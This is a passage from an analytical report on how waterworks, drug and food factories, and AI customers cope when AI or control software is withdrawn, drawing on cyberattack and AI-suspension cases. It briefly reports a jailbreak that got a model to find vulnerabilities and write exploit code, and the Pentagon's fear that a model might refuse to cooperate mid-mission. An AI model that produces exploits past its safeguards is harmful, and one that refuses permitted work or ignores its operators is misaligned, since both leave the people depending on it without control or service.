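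It is less clear whether the operators have stopped using their own judgement. K-water planned to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024, and MakinaRocks' *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS ‘Runway’* says K-water now runs AI at 44. It also reports that operators have had trouble understanding the AI's reasoning, which has limited how much they trust and use it. MakinaRocks is selling K-water a system to explain the AI's decisions, so it has a reason to stress the problem. If the account is accurate, some of the 44 plants depend on their AI less than the word "autonomous" suggests, and the staff there may have kept more of their skill.

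The technology is also spreading to local utilities. In April 2026, Busan announced South Korea's first AI treatment plant for a local waterworks, at Myeongjang (Busan Metropolitan City, *Mayor Park Heong-joon*, 2026). If the AI is withdrawn for a long time, a city that runs only a few plants may find it harder than K-water to send an experienced crew to the affected plant.

### Utilities that ran by hand

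No published case describes a waterworks that suddenly lost an AI on which it relied. The closest cases are cyberattacks on ordinary digital controls.

In November 2023 the Iranian-backed group CyberAv3ngers attacked the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, through an Israeli-made controller, according to WaterISAC, the American water industry's centre for sharing security information. The controller ran a booster station that pumps water to two townships. Hammer, who writes a newsletter, reports that the operators took it offline and ran the station by hand. Citing CISA, he says the wider campaign compromised at least 75 controllers of the same make in the United States, at least 34 of them at water and wastewater systems. CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* told utilities to use strong passwords and deal with equipment connected insecurely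 to the internet.

Aliquippa's staff had to keep water moving at the right pressure but didn't have to choose a coagulant dose, so we can learn little from their case about the hardest part of running a treatment plant.

Arkansas City, Kansas, is a closer comparison, because the attack there on 22 September 2024 hit the treatment works itself. WaterWorld's *Arkansas City water treatment facility faces cybersecurity incident* (2024) reports that the city manager, Randy Frazer, said the plant had switched to manual operation "out of caution", the water was safe and service had continued. Mondaq's *Hackers Attack Water Treatment Plant in Arkansas City Prompting Federal Investigation* (2024) reports that a day later he said the attack had disabled the plant's control systems and had come with a ransom demand, so it is unclear whether the staff chose to turn off working controls or had already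 lost them. WaterISAC's *Incident Awareness* (2024) treats the manual operation as a precaution.

In one respect, these crews had a harder job than a crew that loses only its AI, because they gave up digital controls that would normally keep running after an AI stops. They still kept the water flowing. If Arkansas City could treat its water by hand, a plant with the same people and working controllers should be able to manage without an AI that chooses set-points.

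But staff at a plant run by AI may not have the same skills. The staff in both places knew how to work by hand, and nothing in the accounts suggests that an AI had been making their decisions for years. The accounts also don't mention a storm or a sudden change in the raw water. The statements about Arkansas City were made in the first two days by its own officials, who had reason to reassure residents. They are good evidence that a skilled crew can take over at once, but they don't show whether it could carry on for a month.

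### When an attacker has the controls

An attack can harm a plant in ways that losing its AI cannot. An attacker can change the instructions and hide the change from the operators. If a vendor switches off its model, the last set-points may become unsuitable, but the sensors still give accurate readings and nobody is choosing the settings to cause harm.

Iranian-affiliated attackers tried to load malicious files onto controllers and manipulated the data on operators' screens in a campaign against American water, energy and local government systems, according to HSToday's *CISA, FBI and EPA Update Advisory on Iran-Affiliated Threats to Critical Infrastructure*. The agencies' advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), says this disrupted operations and cost money "in a few cases".

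After such an attack, the crew can't assume that the chlorine reading on the screen is correct. They have to test the water by hand, for example with the colour-change kits that the EPA accepts where a state has approved them. An attacker can also send the equipment false commands. Hammer reports that in January 2024 attackers guessed the password to a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. An AI that had merely stopped would not send false commands, though it might leave a valve open.

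Switching the controls off can therefore be the safer choice. Frazer pointed out that the attackers could not manipulate Arkansas City's system while it was down. The same reasoning applies to an AI that an attacker has taken over, or one that has begun to ignore its operators. Shutting it down leaves the crew with more work but stops the bad commands.

People may also stop a plant that they could safely have kept running. In February 2020, ransomware encrypted the screens at an American gas pipeline company without affecting the controllers. Hammer, again citing CISA, reports that the company never lost control of the pipeline but shut it for about two days because it could no longer see what was happening. A waterworks whose AI only gives advice could also shut down if its operators had come to rely on the AI's warnings.

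## What happens to medicines and food when AI quality checks stop

A factory that makes medicines or food can usually stop production if the AI that inspects its vials or sandwiches fails, whereas a waterworks has to keep producing because a town uses water about as fast as the works can treat it. The factory's managers can halt the line and keep the unchecked goods in a warehouse without immediately harming customers. The first harm is delay and, with food, waste. People are hurt later if the delay lasts until pharmacies or shops run out, but they can be hurt at once if the factory keeps shipping unchecked goods.

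A few products can't be held while staff replace a lost check. Fluorine-18, the radioactive ingredient in a common tracer for cancer scans, loses half its activity every 110 minutes. If a factory holds a batch for four hours, only 22 per cent of the activity is left and the hospital has to postpone scans. The maker of such a tracer needs a fallback that takes over at least as quickly as one at a waterworks.

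### Inspecting vials without AI

Makers of injectable drugs check every filled vial for cracks, loose stoppers and floating particles. On a fast line, cameras photograph each vial and software accepts or rejects it. Older software applies fixed rules, such as rejecting any vial with a dark spot above a certain size, and can mistake an air bubble for a particle. AI trained on pictures of real defects can be better at telling the two apart, so the factory throws away fewer good vials.

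If the AI stops, the cheapest fallback is the older software, which keeps the line running at most of its speed but wastes more vials. This works only if the factory has kept that software and shown that it still catches the defects.

Otherwise people have to inspect the vials by eye. The standard European method takes about ten seconds a vial, five against a white background and five against a black one. Suppose a production line normally inspects 400 vials a minute for ten hours a day, or 240,000 a day. A human inspector, who needs regular breaks to rest their eyes, might inspect six a minute for five hours, or 1,800 a day. Twenty trained inspectors would get through 36,000 a day, 15 per cent of normal output.

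How soon patients notice depends on the stock. If the company has S days' worth of finished vials and its fallback produces a fraction f of normal output, the stock lasts

S ÷ (1 − f) days.

A company with 60 days of stock and 20 inspectors can fill orders for about 71 days. With 53 inspectors, output rises to 40 per cent of normal and the stock lasts 100 days. But hospitals that hear of a shortage may order extra. If orders double, the company with 20 inspectors runs out in 32 days.

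The loss of AI in the laboratory usually matters less. If AI can't count the colonies of bacteria on a culture plate, a trained analyst can count them instead. In the standard sterility test, the laboratory incubates samples for 14 days, so a few extra hours at the end make little difference.

### Releasing a batch without a final test

Some factories have less to fall back on because they no longer run every test on the finished product. A tablet maker might shine infrared light on the powder as it enters the press and use a statistical model, or an AI, to work out how much drug the powder contains. If this predicts the finished tablet's contents well enough, the company doesn't need to dissolve a sample of tablets in the laboratory. Regulators call this real-time release testing, and it can replace some or all of the tests on a finished medicine, according to the *Guideline on Real Time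 Release Testing* (2025).

The main international guidance comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together medicines regulators and drug companies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes it in Europe as *ICH Q8, Q9 and Q10 Questions and answers (R5)* (2025), and *FDA adopts updated ICH Q8/Q9/Q10 Questions & Answers (R5)* reports that the American regulator has adopted the same text. The guidance treats a broken instrument very differently from a bad result.

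If the measuring equipment breaks down, the company can switch to a backup method, which may be the old laboratory test. It should have proposed this backup when it applied for approval of the medicine. A company that did so can start laboratory testing the same day, while one that didn't may have to hold its tablets until it agrees on a new method with the regulator. In either case, the company must record the breakdown as a deviation from normal procedure, which inspectors may examine.

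If the equipment works but the results are bad or drifting towards failure, the company has to investigate and can't use a laboratory test to release the batch instead. The European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018), part of the EU's manufacturing rules, also bans this and requires a contingency procedure in case a sensor or other equipment fails.

Annex 17 doesn't let a passed sterility test overrule a failed record from the steriliser, because the test covers only a small sample. If 1 per cent of the vials in a batch are contaminated and the laboratory tests 20 of them, the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. A company that could choose the test after seeing bad process data would usually get a pass for such a batch.

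Suppose the vendor of the tablet maker's AI withdraws it at noon. The company can use the morning's results in deciding whether to release the batch, but the afternoon's tablets, which the AI didn't check, go to the laboratory. But if the vendor withdrew the AI because it had been giving wrong answers, the morning's results are in doubt, and perhaps last month's as well. The company then has to find out which of its medicines are affected, including those already in pharmacies.

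These rules also stop a company from turning off an AI whose results look bad and calling the shutdown a breakdown. An inspector reading the deviation record can ask what the results were just before the equipment stopped.

A factory that uses real-time release still keeps some laboratory skill, because it must keep testing stored samples of every product to check that the medicine lasts until its expiry date. The same chemists and instruments could test new batches in an emergency, though perhaps not as fast as the factory makes them.

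### Europe's draft rules on AI

European regulators are writing rules for AI in medicine factories. The EU drafted them with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of national inspectorates. PIC/S's *Annex 22* contains the draft, which covers AI in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

For these uses, the draft allows only models that don't keep learning while in use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI, including large language models, "should not be used" there. A factory could use it for less critical work if a qualified person makes sure the output is suitable.

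If officials shut down a large language model, a European factory that followed the draft would lose help with its paperwork but could still inspect vials. A vial inspection model that the draft permits is usually small enough to run on a computer in the factory, and it is unlikely to have cost the $100 million in computing power that would bring it under the AI Kill Switch Act.

The limit may not last. Regulators received about 1,300 comments on the draft, according to compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari's article *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* in Pharmaceutical Online. Many in the industry want generative AI allowed. EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to ask experts which safeguards might make that possible, according to its *Good manufacturing practice* (2026). One question was what risks arise when the safeguards run on equipment the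 manufacturer doesn't control.

Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the vendor of a hosted model can change it whenever it chooses, so a factory may not know when its test results have gone out of date. If the final rules allow hosted generative models, a shutdown order from Washington could also stop inspection lines in Europe.

Annex 22 was still a draft when Bhandari's article appeared on 4 November 2026. EMA had said in February that it expected a final text by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the publication date. Drapeau reports that the inspectors planned to send their final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026, which would fit the later date.

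The draft contains no clause on what a factory should do if it loses a model. Two other clauses would help a little by requiring a model to do at least as well as the process it replaces, which means the factory has to measure its inspectors' performance before installing the AI. Drapeau thinks most companies have never measured this. Managers could use the figure as a standard for the fallback, but the draft doesn't require them to keep inspectors who can still meet it.

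The draft also suggests that a model might mark doubtful cases as "undecided" so that the factory could pass them to a person. If the invented line did this with 1 per cent of its vials, inspectors would see 2,400 a day. That would keep one or two inspectors in practice, but the fallback needs 20.

Until Annex 22 takes effect, the general rules on factory computers in Annex 11 apply, which regulators last updated substantially in 2011, according to the European Pharmaceutical Review. For computers that support critical processes, Annex 11 requires companies to have a way to keep the process going after a breakdown, such as a manual system. They must decide how quickly the substitute has to start, based on the risk, and document and test the arrangements. The regulators consulted on a revised Annex 11 along with Annex 22, so this wording may change, but the requirement is worth keeping.

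### Merck and the vaccine stockpile

On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and disabled about 40,000 computers at the American drug company Merck. The attack stopped manufacturing, research and sales, which shows how a digital failure at a drug company can affect patients.

Merck restored the last steps of production first. A month after the attack, the company told investors that it had largely restored packaging and partly restored formulation, the step that turns active ingredients into finished doses. It was still not producing ingredients in bulk. During that month Merck could pack and ship what it had already made, but it wasn't replacing the stock it shipped.

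The gap was clearest for Gardasil 9, a vaccine against the human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer. Merck borrowed doses from a stockpile kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which reduced its reported third-quarter sales by about $240 million. Merck attributed the borrowing partly to the production shutdown and partly to higher demand than it had expected, so we can't attribute all of the $240 million to the attack.

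Merck stopped making bulk ingredients for over a month after the attack, but it estimated its lost sales in 2017 at only about $260 million, well under 1 per cent of its $40 billion revenue. Stocks of finished medicine, the government's stockpile and Merck's outside manufacturers, which the attack did not reach, covered most of the shortfall.

Merck borrowed doses because it was short of them, but this doesn't mean that any patient missed a vaccination. The stockpile acted as a buffer, and Merck had to refill it afterwards. A second company with the same trouble that autumn would have had less to borrow. Many medicines have no public stockpile, and patients have sometimes gone without one of these when regulators closed a factory that made it.

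### Food made since the last good check

Food factories organise their safety checks around critical control points, the steps at which they must control a hazard to keep the food safe. Examples are baking a chicken pie to kill bacteria and scanning it for metal. For each step, the factory sets a limit, checks at intervals that the limit is being met, and decides beforehand what to do if it isn't.

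Suppose a packing line runs at 200 packs a minute and a worker tests the metal detector every hour by sending through a pack with a small piece of metal inside. At ten o'clock the detector catches it, and at eleven it doesn't. The detector failed at some point in between, and nobody knows when. Any pack since ten may contain metal, so the factory holds

200 × 60 = 12,000 packs.

If the detector failed just before eleven, nearly all of these packs are fine, but the factory must still hold them until it has checked them. That takes an hour with a working detector at the same speed, or more than three hours if ten workers inspect them by hand at ten seconds a pack. Testing the detector every 15 minutes would have cut the hold to 3,000 packs.

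Now suppose an AI does the check, and its vendor cuts it off at 10.40. This is less serious than the broken detector, because the factory knows when the checks stopped. The AI was working until then, so packs made earlier don't need to be rechecked. The factory has to recheck only 100 packs if the line stops automatically within 30 seconds, but 12,000 if nobody notices for an hour.

Far more packs are affected if the vendor withdraws the AI because an update damaged it ten days earlier. A line that runs 16 hours a day has produced 1.92 million packs since then. Many are already in people's kitchens, so the factory needs a recall. The update caused that harm, not the withdrawal, and each further day with the AI on would have added 192,000 packs.

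Many AI checks on food have little to do with safety. If a camera that removes bruised apples stops, nobody is hurt, and the grower can sell the fruit unsorted at a lower price. But if a camera that checks labels stops, a curry with peanuts could go into a box for a curry without them, and someone with a peanut allergy who eats it could die within the hour. A manager who keeps that line running after the camera stops risks other people's lives to avoid a few hours' delay.

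The temptation is stronger with fresh food, because holding it uses up its shelf life. A bag of salad that keeps for seven days loses more than a quarter of that time if the factory holds it for two.

### How JBS and Asahi coped

The meat company JBS discovered a ransomware attack on Sunday 30 May 2021. The company shut down affected systems in North America and Australia, and its American beef plants were idle that Tuesday. JBS handled about a fifth of the country's beef. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that American plants slaughtered 94,000 cattle that day, about 26,500 (22 per cent) fewer than a week earlier.

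By that Thursday, JBS said all its plants were fully running again. It estimated that it had lost less than a day's production and expected to make that up by the end of the following week. The company credited encrypted backup servers for the recovery. Because the systems were repaired quickly, we learn little from this case about running a meat plant by hand. JBS also paid the attackers $11 million. Meanwhile, the government had asked other meat companies to take more animals where they could.

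The stoppage ended before shops ran out of the meat in their refrigerators and while farms could still hold their cattle, which can wait a few days at some cost in feed.

The Japanese brewer Asahi had a much longer disruption. A ransomware attack on 29 September 2025 disabled the systems it used to take orders and ship goods in Japan, and production stopped at most of its factories there. All six breweries had restarted by 2 October. Staff took orders by telephone and fax and recorded them on paper.

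Asahi could handle only part of its trade on paper. In October, sales at its beer business in Japan were still more than 90 per cent of the previous year's, but soft drink sales fell to about 60 per cent. In late November, the company expected deliveries to return to normal only by February 2026. The breweries took three days to restart, but the delivery system took more than four months to recover, so a drill that timed only the restart would have missed most of the disruption.

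JBS relied on a spare copy of its systems for a few days, while Asahi relied for months on people who could do the work slowly. A factory that loses a hosted AI may have neither a spare copy nor people who can do the work.

A stoppage like this can also leave shops short of food. A cyberattack on the British supermarket chain Co-op in 2025 disrupted deliveries, left some stores without enough fresh food and cost it more than £200 million in sales, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. Most supermarket customers can go to another store, but shortages are more serious for people in villages with only one shop.

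### The French refrigerators

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers destroyed food in French supermarkets by accessing the internet-connected controllers that run the refrigerators and freezers. About 700 stores had trouble, according to The Business Times, including branches of Intermarché, Coopérative U and Carrefour. Early counts differ, with Intermarché alone giving figures from 150 to 300.

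Freezers periodically warm their cooling coils to melt the ice on them. The attackers lengthened this defrosting from one hour to eight and set the temperature as high as 50 °C, according to Antena 3's *Cum au fost atacate sute de frigidere din magazinele din Franța* (2026), a Romanian report that draws on *Le Monde*. The longer cycle also delayed the alarms. Charles Dezon, who owns an Intermarché near Bordeaux, thinks the attack on his store began at about 11 p.m. Nobody noticed until 4 a.m., when a delivery driver found the storeroom flooded by a sprinkler that the heat had set off.

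Elsewhere the attack started fires, and Paris prosecutors are investigating them, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). The controllers came from the Danish company Danfoss, which said most were old products that no longer received security updates.

If Danfoss had simply withdrawn its software that night, the result would have been much milder, and the room would not have heated up to 50 °C. A refrigerator with its own thermostat would probably have held its last setting. Even if the cooling had stopped, the food would have warmed slowly. Without power, a full household freezer stays cold for about 48 hours and a refrigerator for about four hours if nobody opens them, though the open cabinets in a shop warm faster.

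An attacker can also hide the damage, as at a waterworks. In August 2026, researchers from the security company Claroty had shown that someone who controlled one of these Danfoss models could turn off the cooling and display false temperatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. Shop staff would then need a separate thermometer to find the fault.

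Losses varied widely between shops. Jérémy Beziaud, who manages an Intermarché in Normandy, had his refrigerators working again the same day but threw away €3,000 of food, which he expected would take nearly a week to replace. Two supermarkets in Haguenau, in Alsace, lost €270,000 of goods between them. Intermarché's chief executive, Thierry Cotillard, thought the attack could cost tens of millions of euros nationwide, according to NDTV Profit's *France Supermarkets Hit By Cyberattack As Hackers Raise Fridge Temperatures To 50°C* (2026). A total of €20 million would be about €29,000 a store, which is plausible given the losses reported in Normandy and Haguenau.

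Hostile commands caused these losses, so they aren't evidence of how much harm a shutdown order would do. Cutting off the controllers at eleven that night would probably have saved most of the food.

### Ordinary computers and AI

Merck, JBS, Asahi and the French supermarkets lost the use or control of ordinary computers. There seems to be no documented case of a medicine or food shortage that began when someone switched off an AI.

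Bhandari describes a European drug company that used an AI tool to judge how serious the faults reported in its factories were. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. There, the tool looked for words such as "sterile" and rated faults medium or low when it didn't find them, including some that should have been rated high. Staff had approved each rating and noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

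Bhandari doesn't report that production suffered when the company imposed this limit. The harm he describes came from leaving the AI on.

In the United States, too, the known problems have come from careless use of AI. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration reprimanded a manufacturer for using AI to write product specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality staff. If the AI had become unavailable, the company would have had to write these documents itself.

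Losing an AI inspector should generally do less damage than these cyberattacks did. Merck lost its manufacturing, research and sales computers in one morning, while a factory that loses its inspection model still has its recipes, orders and stock records. But the loss of a model may be harder to recover from. JBS's competitors were unharmed and could take some of its cattle, which they couldn't have done if they had all lost the same AI. A withdrawn model may also never come back, whereas Merck and JBS could restore their systems.

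### Medicines and food compared

| | Medicines | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer time | weeks or months for many products, hours for radioactive tracers | days for fresh food, months for tins |
| Substitute for the check | older software, trained inspectors, laboratory tests | another detector, sorting by hand, sale at a lower grade |
| Substitute for the product | another maker's version, if there is one | usually another brand or another food |
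| Hurt first if the factory holds its goods | patients whose drug has a single maker | farmers, factories and shops, who lose money |
| Hurt first if it ships them unchecked | patients who receive a contaminated injection | people with allergies or weak immune systems |

Food stocks usually run out sooner than medicine stocks, but food is easier to replace. A family that can't buy one brand of sausages can buy another, so a stoppage costs money long before anyone goes hungry. But a patient may depend on a drug that only one factory makes and that has no substitute. A medicine stoppage usually leaves more time to prepare, but it does more harm if nobody prepares.

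The release rules for medicines and food also differ. The ICH guidance requires an independent review of test results and manufacturing records before a batch of medicine goes on sale, whether it had real-time or final testing. Most food doesn't need a comparable sign-off for each batch, so unchecked food is more likely than unchecked medicine to reach the public.

Before switching off a faulty AI, an official first needs to find out whether factories will stop their lines without it. If they will, and shops and pharmacies are well stocked, the official can probably act at once. The decision is harder for a radioactive tracer that decays in hours, or a drug whose only maker has three weeks of stock and no trained inspectors.

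## What happened when AI and software services were withdrawn

No waterworks, medicine factory or food plant is known to have suddenly lost an AI system it depended on. But in 2026, governments and vendors withdrew AI services from people in other kinds of work, or announced that they would. These cases, and the largest sudden failure of ordinary software, help show how much notice users get, what they switch to and who is hurt.

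### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of its newest AI model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Washington time, the company received an export-control order. The order required it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

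The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic objected that this was no reason to recall a commercial product. In its own tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. These claims come from a company defending its product, and the government's letter contained nothing to check them against. *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic still said the government should be able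 to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair process set out in law.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at about 100. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the order, and Anthropic promised to restore it on other companies' cloud platforms as soon as it could.

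By then Anthropic had changed the safeguards. A new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, now blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8. This is a nuisance for programmers, but a medicine factory would have to check that the changed service still worked properly before relying on it again, so its work would be interrupted for longer than Anthropic's service was.

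### What customers lost in June

The executives NDTV interviewed described the suspension as a serious shock. Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, said Indian businesses had learned that "a single foreign government's decision had become their outage". Chandrakant Agrawal of the software company AppSquadz warned that a business can lose whole processes it has redesigned around AI. But neither gave an example of a customer who went without a service, and Agrawal's advice was mostly about possible future suspensions.

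The most specific complaints were about refunds. Many people had upgraded their subscriptions to try Fable 5. Anthropic offered partial refunds to those who upgraded between 9 and 14 June, but some Americans said they had received nothing, according to the Vietnamese report *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* (VTC News). EU customers had more success because EU law gives them 14 days to cancel a digital service.

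Business customers were unlikely to be compensated. A legal commentary on Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a service that the law prohibits, without liability for any resulting loss. If a waterworks had lost its AI under such terms and could not supply clean water overnight, neither the official who ordered the shutdown nor the company that carried it out would have had to pay for the harm.

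There appears to be no documented case in which the suspension harmed a hospital, utility, factory or other essential service. Some disruption may have gone unreported, but it was probably small. The models had been on sale for three days, too short a time for a company to dismiss staff or scrap equipment because of them. Customers could go back to the Claude model they had used the week before, and most offices had the weekend to do it because the order came on a Friday evening.

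The suspension is therefore weak evidence about dependence on AI. The customers were in the same position as the invented waterworks just after it installed its AI, when an abrupt withdrawal did no harm.

### The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude

The US defence department, by contrast, had built Claude into classified systems. Court filings show that it used Claude during the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to NDTV's *In Setback For Anthropic, US Court Refuses To Overturn Pentagon Ban*.

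Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of a later court ruling.

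The 180 days ended on 2 September, and the department had substitutes well before then. xAI signed an agreement with it in February, OpenAI signed one on the day of the ban, and Google and Microsoft followed within months. The removal still seems to have run late, although the lawsuits may have slowed it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) described it as continuing in late September. The department told MeriTalk that it had stopped using the products, according to *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, published eight months after the designation.

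No published account describes a military operation that suffered because of the removal. This is weak evidence that none did, because the armed forces would have strong reasons to keep such a failure secret.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic and permanently blocked the wider campaign against the company, including orders for other federal agencies to cut ties with it. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion from defence work by two votes to one.

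The two courts applied different laws. The law Judge Lin applied requires the supplier to have a bad motive, and the appeals court did not dispute her finding that Anthropic had none. But the appeals court's majority read the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, as requiring only a reasonable fear of the risk, so the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought both laws required malicious intent. Anthropic has since asked the appeals court to rehear the case, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

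The Pentagon won by arguing that it could not safely depend on Claude. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department cited researchers at one agency whom Claude would not help and a possible operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms. It feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. This is the argument from harm, but the department used it to justify removing an AI system early, while it still had time to replace it. People who want to limit dependence on AI use the same reasoning.

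### Cursor and the value of a deadline

On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. Cursor is a tool that programmers use to write software with a choice of AI models, and SpaceX had just bought it. OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms of service, because companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them before. It gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, but would not supply any new models during that time.

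Cursor's users had several ways to prepare for losing OpenAI's models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI served only 5 per cent of Cursor's customers, and Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models there. Programmers who wanted to stay with OpenAI could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor.

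In the end they did not have to. When 12 November came, OpenAI extended the deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, with stronger rules on how customers may use its models and what they produce. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the agreement also covers OpenAI's newest models. (SpaceX had renamed Cursor that week.)

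Nobody lost the service, so the case can't show how much harm 76 days' notice prevents, but it does show that notice gives the two sides time to settle a dispute before customers suffer. Because the deadline moved, a plant that had hired operators for 12 November would have spent the money early, and its managers might not hire them next time.

Vendors also routinely retire old models. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5 and several related models on 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for programmers. OpenAI gave the usual six months' notice and named a replacement for each model. It will not redirect requests after the deadline, so software that still uses an old model will get an error message. Versions that customers have trained on their own data will stop working the same day.

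Switching models takes work even when the company names a replacement. The replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for the text that customers send, and the new models lack some settings that the old ones accepted. A factory's program that checks food labels with GPT-5 would fail on 11 December if the person who wrote it had left and nobody else had read the notice.

GPT-5's first version dates from August 2025 and will have lasted 16 months when it is withdrawn. If other hosted models last as long, a plant that keeps its control equipment for 10 to 15 years would have to change models seven to eleven times.

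### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike sells software called Falcon that protects computers against attackers. Falcon runs so deep inside Windows that a fault in it can stop the whole computer. Early on Friday 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers a faulty update. The update required 21 pieces of data but Falcon supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed.

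CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many of them crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a correction. Someone had to start them in a special mode and delete the file, often one machine at a time. Nearly all the affected computers were back in service after about ten days.

Hospitals had to switch to paper and postpone care. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, cancelled non-urgent operations and appointments that Friday but kept its emergency departments open. In England, many family doctors lost access to their appointment and records system and wrote prescriptions by hand.

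In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, researchers at the University of California San Diego measured the wider effect by checking over the internet which hospital computer services still responded. Of 2,232 American hospitals, 759 (34 per cent) had at least one service fail. The researchers counted 1,098 failed services and classed 239 as directly related to patient care, such as access to health records. More than half of the failed services returned within six hours, but about 8 per cent took over two days.

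CrowdStrike rejected the study. It said the researchers had not checked whether the affected hospitals used its software, and pointed out that a Microsoft cloud service had also failed around that time. The timing still makes it likely that the update caused many of the failures, but the exact share is uncertain. The researchers also did not follow patients, so the study shows that hospitals lost services but not how many people became sicker as a result.

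Once a provider decides to restore a hosted AI model, it can usually do so much faster than companies recovered from the CrowdStrike failure, because nobody needs to visit the customers' computers. The CrowdStrike failure is a better guide to AI built into machines on site. If a bad update to such a system reached a hundred waterworks, the vendor might correct the file within an hour, but the last plant might still wait days for an engineer.

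### The cases side by side

| Case | Notice to users | Substitute | Duration | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | none | older Claude models, other companies' models | 14 days for some users of Mythos 5, 19 for Fable 5 | disrupted work, refund disputes |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | up to 180 days | OpenAI, xAI, then Google and Microsoft | still in force in November | none published |
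| OpenAI's models in Cursor, 2026 | 76 days, then extended | other models, users' own OpenAI accounts | never took effect | none |
| GPT-5 and related models, 2026 | six months | named newer models | permanent from 11 December | too early to know |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | none | paper, manual work | hours to about ten days | failed hospital services, postponed care |

Users had no warning when they lost Fable 5 in June 2026 or when the CrowdStrike failure crashed their computers, but only the CrowdStrike failure did documented harm to essential services. Many more people relied on the crashed computers than on a three-day-old model. Fable 5 customers could also switch to another model that did nearly the same job, while receptionists who lost their appointment system had only pen and paper. A good substitute that is already running can make up for a lack of notice because it can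 take over quickly.

Notice matters most to users who have no such substitute. The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude in classified systems, even though other suppliers were willing. If Hegseth had ordered staff to turn it off that evening, they could have signed a contract with OpenAI the same day but would have had no replacement ready to use.

### How carefully officials used their powers

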